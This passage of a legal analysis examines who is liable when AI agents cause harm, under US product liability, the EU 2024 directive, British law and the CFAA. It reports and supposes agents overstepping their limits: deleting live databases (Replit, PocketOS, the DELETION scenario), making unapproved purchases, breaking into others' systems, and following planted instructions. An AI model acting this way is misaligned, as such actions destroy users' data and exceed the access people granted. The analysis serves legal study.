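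On Conway's reasoning, DELETION is an easier case than *Garcia*, because the firm is complaining about a safety feature that didn't work, like a faulty blade guard on a table saw, and not about anything the agent wrote. The toolmaker's better argument is that it sells a service, since customers pay by the month and the toolmaker changes the program every few days. This argument is weaker for a coding agent that customers install on their own computers than for one that runs entirely on the toolmaker's servers. In both cases, though, every customer gets the same permission check, and nobody at the toolmaker does any work specifically for the firm.

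### The rulings of 2026

AI companies continue to argue that product liability law doesn't cover their chatbots. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, including by endorsing suicidal ideas. OpenAI's filings in the proceeding, officially called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service" (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). Google argued in a motion that a chatbot's dynamic outputs are not suitable targets for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, May 2026). OpenAI has also asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 mass shooting, arguing that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, "much less a defective one" in the words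 of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

Judges and juries have so far mostly decided these lawsuits on other points. In April 2026, a federal judge let a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI continue, ruling only that parallel state proceedings would not resolve every claim, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

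The verdict that drew the most attention came in March 2026, when a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes the jury as applying "product liability logic to algorithmic design". SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should treat platform features as products, but acknowledges that the court was not willing to do so. SCOCAblog's reading is safer, because a jury can find a company negligent without deciding whether it sold a product or a service. In October 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still listed that question as unsettled in the United States.

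The AI decisions in this line all concern harm to people, mostly young people who died or became ill after using a chatbot. None holds a toolmaker strictly liable for an agent that deleted a file, made a purchase or entered a computer without permission. Plaintiffs have begun to sue over agents' actions, but on other grounds. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX companies over incidents in which AI agents allegedly broke into other organizations' systems. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask the court to order the companies to change their conduct and do not plead a product defect. Shapira and colleagues rightly call the lack of established doctrine for autonomous agents' failures an open problem.

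### What kind of defect is a missing confirmation step?

Under the 1998 Restatement, a product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. It has a *design defect* if it is not reasonably safe because the maker did not use a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the foreseeable risks. It has a *warning defect* if it is not reasonably safe because it lacks reasonable instructions or warnings that would have reduced those risks.

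The category of defect matters because strict liability is much stricter for manufacturing defects than for defects in design or warnings. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how the rules on design and warnings have drifted toward negligence, since the claimant has to show what the maker should reasonably have done. A claimant alleging a manufacturing defect only has to show that the product differs from what the maker intended. If the firm in DELETION can get the bug classed as a manufacturing defect, proof of thorough testing won't help the toolmaker.

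The usual example of a manufacturing defect is a soda bottle with a hairline crack that other bottles from the same production line don't have. A software bug, by contrast, is in every copy, because every customer downloads the same code. The toolmaker can therefore argue that the code is the design, and that a skipped confirmation is a design flaw rather than a manufacturing defect.

The firm would answer that the design is the toolmaker's plan for an agent that stops and asks, and that a programmer made a mistake in turning that plan into code, as a factory worker might misread a drawing. The California Supreme Court's wording in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) supports both sides. A product with a manufacturing defect, the court wrote, "differs from the manufacturer's intended result or from other ostensibly identical units". The agent with the bug differs from the intended result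 but not from other copies, and the word "or" suggests that either difference is enough.

The firm's reading is the better one when the toolmaker has published exactly what the feature does, because a judge can compare the program with that specification. It is much weaker if the toolmaker promised only that the agent would behave sensibly, because no one can say what the intended result was without first deciding how a good agent should behave, which is a question about design.

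A court might not need to classify the defect. Section 3 of the Restatement allows it to infer a defect without proof of which kind, if the accident is of a sort that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes do not fully explain it. The inference is easy when a new car's steering wheel comes off in the driver's hands, and arguably just as easy when an agent acts without asking for confirmation even though its confirmation setting is on.

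If the court does treat the bug as a design defect, the result may depend on which test the state uses. Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a product is defective if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect. A user who switches on a confirmation step expects it to appear, and needs no expert to explain why. People know that software has bugs, as the toolmaker could point out, but they don't expect a bug in the one feature that exists to protect them from the program's other mistakes.

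The *risk-utility test*, which most states favor, weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. *Operational Agency* (2026) connects it to Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula for negligence, which requires a precaution if B < PL. B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. In the paper's application to AI, B includes the cost of content filters and human oversight.

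Suppose the bug gives each business customer a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a loss like the one in DELETION, which came to $100,000 for the firm and its customer together. The expected loss is then $100 per business customer per year. An alternative design could use separate code to block every destructive command unless there is a recorded approval, so that a failure in the confirmation screen would stop the agent instead of letting it act without approval. A toolmaker with thousands of customers writes this code once, so the cost per customer is very likely far below $100.

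California makes the claimant's job easier still. Under *Barker*, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The maker would probably find this hard to prove if a confirmation step failed to appear, because that failure has no obvious benefit.

### When the model makes the mistake

Design claims are much harder to prove when the program works as intended but the model chooses badly. According to National Law Review, a claimant who must propose a better design has trouble doing so if no specific line of code produced the output. If an agent deletes a database, for example, nobody can locate that decision in the language model or propose a corrected version.

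The claimant can avoid much of this difficulty by proposing a change outside the model. A claimant in the position of Jason Lemkin, whose live database Replit's agent deleted, would only need to point to the separation of test and live databases that Replit announced afterward, rather than design a more obedient model.

Federal courts don't admit later safety improvements, such as those Replit announced, as proof that a product was defective, because they fear that companies would otherwise put off repairs. A claimant may still use an improvement to show that a safer design was feasible, if the maker disputes feasibility. California's courts do admit later improvements as proof of a defect in strict liability cases.

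A warning is a poor substitute for either kind of repair. A toolmaker could warn that its agent sometimes runs commands without asking, but the firm switched on the confirmation step because it already knew that an agent can do damage. Warnings matter more after the toolmaker learns of a bug. For example, a customer who bought Cursor after its staff had acknowledged the Plan Mode bugs could argue that the company should have disclosed them. The customer would also have to show that a warning would have made a difference. In Florida, as Conway noted in *Garcia*, a plaintiff who never read the product's warning label loses a failure-to-warn claim.

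### Causation and the company behind the model

To prove causation in DELETION, the firm has to show that it would have refused the deletion if the agent had asked. This should be easy for a live database that the business ran on. It would be harder for a user who had approved the previous fifty requests without reading them, because the toolmaker could argue that the user would have approved the fifty-first too.

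The toolmaker usually holds the records that could answer such questions. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts treat inadequate or selectively kept logs as evidence of a design defect and shift the burden of proof to whoever was best placed to preserve them. This is not current law, but it is appealing in cases where the program that failed to request approval was also supposed to record that failure.

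The firm might also want to sue the model developer, especially if the toolmaker is a small company. In *Garcia*, Conway ruled on a similar claim against Google, which had not made the Character A.I. app. Under Florida law, a component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. The supplier is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character A.I. and had given the app's maker computing infrastructure suited to its specific needs. Conway found that enough for the claim to proceed.

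Most model developers are less involved in the finished product than Google allegedly was. A developer that sells thousands of toolmakers access to the same model on standard terms has little to do with how any one of them builds a confirmation screen. In DELETION the bug is in the toolmaker's code, so to hold the model developer liable, the firm would have to argue that the model was defective because it proposed the deletion. The firm would again have to find an alternative design, but it could not point to a barrier outside the model. A model developer is much more exposed to liability when it also makes the tool, as Anthropic does with Claude Code.

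### Lost data and the economic loss rule

Even if the firm proves that the software is a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the loss, it must still overcome the *economic loss rule*. This rule generally bars a buyer from using product liability or negligence to recover money lost because a product failed, unless the failure also injured someone or damaged other property.

The leading case is *East River Steamship Corporation v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986). Several companies had chartered supertankers with turbines made by Delaval, and the turbines broke down. Nobody was hurt, and only the turbines were damaged. The charterers sued for more than $8 million to cover repairs and lost income while the ships were out of service. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty under negligence or strict liability to prevent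 a product from damaging itself.

Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that when a product damages only itself, the buyer simply hasn't received what they paid for. Contract law covers that loss through warranties, which are promises about a product's quality. Buyers can pay more for a strong warranty or less for a weak one. If they could also sue in tort, they would get protection they hadn't paid for, manufacturers could face claims for lost profits with no clear limit, and "contract law would drown in a sea of tort". *East River* was a maritime case and doesn't bind state courts on state law, but most have adopted some version of the rule.

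Despite the rule, product liability still covers personal injury, damage to property other than the product, and financial losses that follow from either. Some states also allow a claim when a product destroys itself in a sudden and dangerous event such as a fire, and many allow claims for fraud or for breach of a duty that exists independently of the contract. The firm in DELETION suffered no injury or fire, and a bug isn't fraud, so its best hope is that the deleted database counts as *other property*.

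The Supreme Court's later decision in *Saratoga Fishing v. J.M. Martinac* (1997) helps the firm. A fishing boat caught fire and sank because of a defective hydraulic system. Its first owner had added a skiff, a net and spare parts after buying it. The Court held that this equipment was other property, so the later owner who lost it could recover its value in tort. A firm's customer records resemble the net much more than the boat, because the firm created them, they had value before it began using the agent, and the toolmaker never sold them.

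The law can also treat data as property. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court let an insurance agent sue for conversion, the civil counterpart of theft, after a company cut off his access to emails and records on a computer. The judges saw no reason to treat electronic documents differently from paper ones. By that logic, a program that wipes a database damages property just as a machine that destroys paper files does.

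Other courts have been much less receptive. The US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit rejected tort claims by businesses whose computer systems had failed and lost data in *Transport Corporation of America v. IBM* (1994) and again in *Rockport Pharmacy v. Digital Simplistics* (1995). In both cases it treated the loss as a commercial one governed by contract law. A California appeals court held in *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire* (2003) that the loss of a database was not a "direct physical loss" under a company's insurance policy. *Ward* interprets an insurance contract, not tort law, but a toolmaker would cite it.

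Even a court that accepts data as property might not help the firm. In *Neibarger v. Universal Cooperatives* (1992), dairy farmers claimed that a faulty milking system had harmed their cows. The cows were separate property from the milking system, but the Michigan Supreme Court still held that contract law governed the claim, because a commercial buyer of milking equipment can foresee that a bad system might hurt the herd and can bargain over that risk. A firm that lets an agent work on its database can foresee damage to the database just as easily, and the confirmation step shows that both sides had considered it.

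A $75,000 claim can therefore depend on whether the firm's state treats the database as other property. If it does, the firm can probably recover the cost of restoring the database and the income it lost in the meantime. If it doesn't, the entire sum is *pure economic loss*, lost money that doesn't follow from injury to a person or damage to the claimant's other property, and the firm can recover only under its contract with the toolmaker. *Transport Corporation* and *Neibarger* make this outcome a serious possibility even when the defect is undisputed.

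The customer that lost $25,000 has an even weaker claim. If it owns some of the deleted records, it can make the same argument as the firm. If it merely lost business because the firm's service was down, it has suffered pure economic loss and has no contract to sue under.

Product liability does little for the victims in the other two invented cases. The consumer in PURCHASE lost $900, but nothing the consumer owned was damaged. In ENTRY the agent copied files and left the originals intact, so the other company's losses are mainly the cost of investigating and any harm that follows from the disclosure. The company could argue that other property was damaged only if the agent had corrupted or deleted something on that server.

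### Should toolmakers be strictly liable anyway?

Courts or legislatures could remove some of these obstacles. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive expressly covers software, and a bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would treat AI systems as products. Whether strict liability should apply to agents is a separate question from whether it does under current law.

Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court made the classic argument for strict product liability in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. He argued that the manufacturer is best placed to prevent defects, and that it can insure against the remaining injuries and spread the cost among the public. Both points apply to toolmakers. Only the toolmaker sees bug reports from all its customers, and only it can correct the code. A loss of $75,000 might bankrupt a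 ten-person firm, while a toolmaker with 100,000 paying customers could cover ten such losses a year by charging each customer $7.50 more. Some legal scholars cited by Shapira and colleagues also expect liability to push companies toward safer designs.

The usual reply is that customers can prevent losses too, often more cheaply. A firm knows what its database is worth and can back it up, while the toolmaker doesn't know whether a folder holds a hobby project or hospital records. If the toolmaker raises its price equally for everyone to cover these losses, careful customers and hobbyists pay for careless and wealthy ones. This is a good argument for reducing the compensation of a firm that kept no backups, but a weaker one for denying compensation to a firm that relied on a safety feature whose code it couldn't inspect.

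Critics also object that an agent is general-purpose software. A lawnmower maker can foresee most uses of its product, but people use agents for bookkeeping, travel, programming and thousands of other tasks, and no toolmaker can test them all. This objection is strong for the model's choices but weak for a confirmation step, which has to do the same thing whatever the task is. *Acting with AI* similarly keeps ordinary product liability for cases in which the system works as a bounded instrument and the harm comes from a defect in it rather than from extended planning by the AI. Strict liability limited to tooling defects would leave the model's judgment to other rules, but lawyers would then argue at length over whether the tooling or the model had failed.

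Another fear is unlimited liability. A bad software update can reach every customer on the same day, while a bad batch of bottles injures a few people at a time. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Insurers find such losses hard to cover because the claims arrive at once. The law professor Goldman writes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that cases like *Garcia* could lead plaintiffs' lawyers to "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", though he also thinks early wins may give plaintiffs false hope.

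The possibility of an enormous loss also gives a company reason to test updates more thoroughly before releasing them, and a company that does not have to pay for the loss has less reason to do so. A legislature could limit companies' liability by capping damages, or by allowing recovery for the restoration of data but not for lost profits. *Law Proofing the Future* adds that strict liability can make lawsuits cheaper because nobody has to prove fault, but concedes that tort law has mostly not moved toward strict liability.

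The best argument against strict liability, from *East River*, is that parties can allocate the risk better by contract. A business that needs its agent never to delete anything can pay for a warranty, and one that keeps good backups can choose a cheaper plan. This works well between a large bank and its software supplier, whose lawyers negotiate such terms. But the ten-person firm in DELETION clicked "I agree" on terms it could not change, and its customer, who lost $25,000, had no chance to bargain with the toolmaker.

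## Strict liability for defective software in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union has adopted strict liability for defective software, but only for certain kinds of harm to private individuals. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), if a defective agent erases a person's files, that person may be able to claim compensation from the agent's maker without proving carelessness, and the maker can't exclude that claim in its terms. A business that loses its database to the same bug can't claim compensation under the directive.

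The 27 EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the new directive into their national laws. It replaces a 1985 directive, which still governs older products. The new directive originally covered products placed on the market after December 9. In May, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to after December 8, so that products launched on December 9 wouldn't fall between the old and new rules.

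Many countries will probably be late to transpose the directive into national law. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had drafts, with Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia closest to adoption. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps but published no draft, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

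Delay matters to victims because a person generally can't sue a private company under a directive that the country hasn't adopted. Judges must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. If that isn't enough, the victim may have to seek compensation from the state for missing the deadline. Countries that do adopt the directive can't make their rules stricter or looser than it permits. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes this as a significant change from the 1985 approach.

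### Software as a product

American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. Article 4 settles the question for the EU by including software in its definition of a product. Under recital 13, one of the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the articles, software is a product whether it is stored on the customer's device or runs on the maker's servers as a subscription. A toolmaker's argument that it sells a service, not a product, would therefore fail.

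The directive does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover mistakes in an e-book, much as US product liability did not cover the mushroom encyclopedia in *Winter*. A company might use this exception to defend itself against claims over a chatbot's bad advice, but it hardly fits an agent that deletes files, because the harm comes from running the program rather than from anything the user read.

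Software that a company gives away can still count as a product under the directive if the company supplies it in the course of business. Article 2 excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity, so someone who downloads an agent that volunteers maintain as a hobby has no claim against them under the directive. But a company that builds the volunteers' code into an agent it sells is liable for defects in that code. Supplying software in exchange for users' personal data is also commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

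### Whose loss counts

Article 5 allows compensation only for damage suffered by a natural person, not a company. Article 6 covers three kinds of damage: death or personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm; damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes; and, as a new category, the destruction or corruption of data "not used for professional purposes".

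The firm in DELETION fails two of these conditions. If it is a company, it isn't a natural person. If its owner runs it as an individual, the owner is a natural person, but the database served only the business, so the owner can't claim for it either as data or as property. The customer who lost $25,000 can't claim either, even if that customer is a private individual, because recital 24 rules out claims for pure economic loss alone. In the United States the firm can try to persuade a court that its database is other property. In the European Union it has only its claims under national law, such as breach of contract or negligence.

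Suppose a father in Budapest asks an agent to free up space on his home computer. He has switched on a confirmation step for deletions, but a bug skips it, and the agent erases fifteen years of family photographs. If the agent reached the market after December 8, 2026, the directive covers this kind of loss, because he is a natural person and the photographs are data that nobody used for work.

The amount he would receive depends on whether the photographs can be recovered and at what cost. Under Recital 20, compensation includes the cost of recovering or restoring data, so if a specialist charges €1,200 to rescue the photographs, he can claim €1,200. If he can restore them for free from a backup, he may have no material loss. The hardest case is permanent loss, because family pictures have almost no market value. His loss is then mainly sentimental, and Article 6 covers such non-material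 loss only as far as national law allows.

His claim could also fail if he had used some of the pictures to advertise a business. Recital 22 excludes data with any professional use, even if the owner mostly uses it privately. The rule for property is more generous, so if a defective agent wrecked a laptop he used both at home and for work, he could claim for the laptop but not for the files he used for both.

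Neither PURCHASE nor ENTRY produces a claim. The $900 ticket in PURCHASE is pure economic loss. In ENTRY, the victim is a company, and the agent copied its files without destroying them. Recital 20 distinguishes a data leak from the destruction of data.

### When an agent is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. This single test covers what American law divides into manufacturing, design and warning defects, so the father doesn't have to argue about whether a bug belongs to the design. The court considers what the public at large is entitled to expect rather than what he hoped for. An agent that merely writes clumsy letters is not defective under this test, because poor quality alone doesn't make a product unsafe.

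Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A lapse by the user doesn't always relieve the maker of liability either, because the court must take account of reasonably foreseeable use. Recital 31 extends this to some misuse, such as a machine operator losing concentration. A user who approves requests without reading them has lapsed in much the same way, and a toolmaker that knows people do this may have to design for it.

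The outcome is less certain when the program works as intended but the model chooses badly. The court must consider the effect of any ability to learn after sale, and recital 32 says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm this causes. That helps the claimant considerably more than a rule requiring proof of a better design. But the recital can't replace the test in Article 7, and the toolmaker will argue that everyone knows models make mistakes. The father's better answer is that, because people know this, they expect a barrier between a model's mistake and an irreversible deletion.

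The test also includes safety-related cybersecurity requirements, which matter when an outsider plants instructions in an email or web page. If the agent was defective because it was too easy to manipulate, Article 13 prevents the toolmaker from reducing its liability by blaming the attacker. The toolmaker can still dispute the defect, and could argue that the public isn't entitled to expect a complete defense against planted instructions because no one has one.

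### Who has to pay

The manufacturer is liable first, and Article 4 defines "manufacturer" to include a company that puts its own brand on an agent someone else built. Article 8 also makes the manufacturer liable for defective components it integrated. A toolmaker that builds on another company's model therefore can't avoid liability for a defect in that model by telling the claimant to sue the model developer.

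A private claimant may also sue the model developer if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The developer is not liable if it proves that the toolmaker's design or instructions caused the defect. When both companies are liable, the claimant can collect the full amount from either and leave them to divide it between themselves. In a case like PocketOS, where the model proposed the deletion and the toolmaker's program allowed it, this rule would save a private claimant a great deal of argument.

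Many toolmakers are American. When a manufacturer is established outside the EU, Article 8 lets the claimant also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. If neither exists in the EU, the claimant can sue a fulfillment service provider, a company that handles at least two of warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. These rules suit physical goods better than software. A customer who downloads an agent directly from a Californian website may find no importer to sue, and no fulfillment service provider either, since a download needs no warehousing or shipping.

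An app store could be liable instead in some cases. A distributor becomes liable if the claimant asks it to identify a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month. The same rule applies to an online marketplace only if it presents the product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think that the marketplace, or a trader it controls, provides it. Otherwise the father still has a valid claim against the American manufacturer, but he would have to pay to enforce it abroad.

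### Proof and presumptions

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Because the toolmaker holds most of the evidence, Article 9 lets a claimant who presents a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure. The father might request the agent's command logs, earlier reports of the same bug and the record of the update that introduced it. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, but it can require the toolmaker to present technical material in an understandable form. American lawyers are used to such orders, but they are a change in parts of Europe. Reed Smith notes that Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond its existing rules.

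A toolmaker that shows it needs evidence can also ask for disclosure of the father's settings and approval history.

Article 10 then lets the court presume a defect when the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, when the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or when an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Recital 46 gives the example of an exploding glass bottle. A deletion that skips an active confirmation step is about the closest software equivalent. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of such a defect.

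A further, more controversial presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is *likely* for the court to presume it. Recital 48 mentions machine learning and adds that the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. This presumption makes claims easier to prove in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of certainty. It may change very little in Ireland, where a civil claimant ordinarily has to show only that something is more likely than not. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

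### Updates and the maker's defenses

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. For software that changes every week, this defense would defeat most claims. Article 11 therefore removes it when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates, or from the absence of an update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. If the confirmation step worked on the day the father installed the agent and an update broke it in March, the toolmaker is still liable.

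The directive doesn't require toolmakers to issue updates, and a toolmaker isn't responsible when the owner declines to install one. But a toolmaker that leaves a dangerous flaw unrepaired may be liable for the resulting damage.

An update can also bring an older agent under the new rules if it substantially modifies the agent. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial if the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee it and it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk. For example, an update that lets a 2025 coding assistant run commands, when before it could only suggest code, would very likely qualify.

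The toolmaker also has a defense if it proves that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This defense does not cover a bug that ordinary testing would find. It is more useful against a claim about strange model behavior, although researchers already know that models can behave strangely. Countries may restrict the defense, and Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith.

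The court can also reduce or refuse compensation because of the injured person's own fault. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage. The toolmaker would surely argue that a father who kept fifteen years of photographs in one place was negligent too. National courts would have to decide whether a private person is careless not to make backups, and they may well be more lenient with him than with a business.

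The toolmaker can't rely on its terms of service to avoid liability. Article 15 forbids any contract term or national law that limits or excludes this liability toward the injured person, and recital 56 rules out financial caps. The ban covers only claims under the directive, so it doesn't help the firm in DELETION, whose terms fall under separate rules on unfair contracts. The father has three years to sue from when he knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the responsible company. His claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

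### The Consumer Protection Act in Great Britain

The United Kingdom left the EU before the new directive existed. In Great Britain the main statute is still the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament passed to implement the 1985 directive. The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", and lawyers have long doubted that a downloaded program counts as goods. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the Act as applying to physical products.

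Two decisions on other statutes show why it is still unclear whether software alone is a product. In *St Albans City and District Council v ICL* (1996), a faulty program led a council to set a local tax too low. Sir Iain Glidewell remarked in the Court of Appeal that a disk carrying a program is goods but the program by itself is not. On that view, an agent would be a product if sold on a disk but not if downloaded. The EU's Court of Justice went further in *Computer Associates v The Software Incubator* (2021), an English dispute about a sales representative's rights. It held that supplying a program electronically with a permanent license could be a sale of goods. A monthly subscription to an agent grants no such license, so the decision does not settle whether an agent supplied that way is a product.

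Software inside physical products has also raised doubts. *Autonomous vehicles, software and product liability*, published by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, notes that the Law Commissions of England and Scotland asked in 2018 whether the Act's treatment of defective software in automated vehicles needed review.

The father would probably lose in Great Britain even if a judge accepted that the agent was a product. The Act covers injury and damage to private property worth more than £275, and does not mention data. English courts have been reluctant to treat data like a physical possession. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal refused to let a company keep a customer's database until the customer paid its bill, although a garage may keep a car for that reason. The firm in DELETION would also lose, because the Act excludes business property.

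Unlike the rest of the UK, Northern Ireland has to implement the new EU directive by December 9, 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. Once it has done so, someone in Belfast could have a claim that someone in Liverpool lacks.

British law may change as well. The 1987 Act is "no longer fit for purpose", according to the Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025). The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends reforms for England and Wales, opened a public consultation on October 8, 2026, which closes on January 14, 2027. The final report should follow in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to act before any new rules took effect.

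The Law Commission's *Product liability* provisionally proposes including software and AI systems in the definition of a product, however they are delivered, and compensating for destroyed or corrupted data. A court could presume a defect in cases of "exceptional evidential difficulties", which sounds narrower than the EU's "excessive difficulties". The proposed definition would also cover design features of social media and other platforms, which the EU's definition does not mention.

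The British government has separately promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). The consultation could eventually matter to people whose agents follow an attacker's planted instructions, but the government has not yet said what kind of liability it is considering.

### Too much liability, or too little?

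Companies can fairly complain that the EU's test of defect is vague. A carmaker can measure how quickly a brake responds, but nobody has established how often the public may expect an agent to misjudge a command. The legal scholar Mindy Duffourc argues, in the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), that AI products are hard to assess in the usual way because they exhibit "behavior" instead of the static conditions typical of traditional products. As in the United States, the objection applies mostly to claims about the model's choices, not to claims about a confirmation step. The first companies sued over those choices will learn the standard only when a court rules against them.

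National differences add to the uncertainty. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have drafted lower thresholds for presuming a defect when proof is difficult, which may conflict with the ban on national variations.

The presumptions can also make companies pay for defects that nobody has found. Their right to rebut may be worth little if they can't explain the model either. The Law Commission, as quoted by Freshfields, describes AI as "opaque even to experts or AI developers". But a toolmaker can use a good log to show that its program requested approval and that the user gave it, without explaining the model's reasoning. The toolmaker is also far better placed than the user to keep that log. And the claimant has to show that a defect is likely before a court can presume one because of the difficulty of proving it.

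Inside Privacy expects more claims because the directive covers software, more types of harm and property damage of any amount. Compensation for lost private data should cost little. If one private user in 10,000 had a €1,200 recovery bill each year, full compensation would cost twelve cents per user per year, before legal expenses. The cost would be much higher if a disaster hit every customer at once, and the directive allows no cap on the total.

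Few people will hire a lawyer over €1,200, so consumers with a right to compensation may rarely be paid. However, EU law lets approved consumer organizations sue on behalf of many people, which makes small claims more practical when one bug affects thousands of users.

The exclusion of professional data is harder to defend. The European Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, excluded only data used *exclusively* for professional purposes. It would have protected a freelance translator who keeps family records and client invoices in the same files. The final text does not protect the translator, and recital 22 gives the risk of too many lawsuits as the reason for the change. The translator and the ten-person firm in DELETION usually have no more bargaining power than the father.

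The case for excluding pure economic loss is stronger, because one faulty update could expose a manufacturer to claims with no clear limit. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the consumer in PURCHASE, who lost a fixed $900 because a promised safeguard failed. Negligence law may not help much either, and the Commission has withdrawn its separate proposal on AI liability, as SCL's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* notes. The consumer has to rely on the contract with the toolmaker or on payments law.

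## Access, permission and intent: computer misuse law

Product liability doesn't help the company in ENTRY in either the United States or Europe, because the agent copied the company's files without damaging them. The incident looks more like a break-in than an accident. The United States and the United Kingdom both have statutes against computer break-ins, and the American ones allow the victim to sue as well as the government to prosecute.

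Computer misuse statutes depend on three elements. *Access* means entering a computer system or some part of it. *Permission*, which American lawyers usually call authorization, is the consent of whoever has the right to decide who may enter. *Intent* is what the person responsible for the entry meant or knew at the time. When a human hacker breaks in, the person who enters the system is also the person whose intent matters. With an agent, a program makes the entry, and the person who started the program may never have heard of the computer it entered.

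### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US federal law against unauthorized access to computers. It is a criminal statute first, and it isn't a general code of computer conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime* (2014) describes it as filling "cracks and gaps" in the protection that other laws give. It covers any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice means nearly every computer on the internet. These are the offenses most likely to matter for agents:

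| Provision | Conduct | Required mental state |
|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(2) | Entering a computer without authorization, or exceeding authorized access, and obtaining information | Intentional entry |
| 1030(a)(4) | Entering in the same way to further a fraud, and obtaining something of value | Knowledge, and intent to defraud |
| 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code or command that damages a computer | Knowing transmission and intentional damage |
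| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Entering without authorization and causing damage | Intentional entry, reckless damage |
| 1030(a)(5)(C) | Entering without authorization and causing damage and loss | Intentional entry, with no mental state required for the damage |

A person can break this law by causing damage they never foresaw, but only if they entered the computer intentionally. No offense in the table covers careless entry. When Congress rewrote the statute in 1986, it replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the rule on entry, and a Senate committee said the aim was to punish intentional intrusions rather than mistaken, inadvertent or careless ones.

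Section 1030(g) lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue the violator for compensation or a court order. The claimant must also show one of five aggravating factors, and businesses nearly always rely on the one that requires losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists this threshold among the elements of a civil claim. The reasonable cost of investigating an intrusion counts toward the $5,000. If the company in ENTRY hires a forensic specialist at $400 an hour, it passes the threshold in thirteen hours. The company has two years to sue.

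The last sentence of the same subsection protects toolmakers by barring civil actions under it "for the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware." Congress added this bar in 2001, two years after Toshiba agreed to a settlement worth about $2.1 billion in a lawsuit under the CFAA over faulty floppy-disk controllers in laptops. The firm in DELETION therefore can't sue under the CFAA over a skipped confirmation step. The bar applies only to CFAA suits, so it doesn't affect the firm's claims under state product liability, negligence and contract law.

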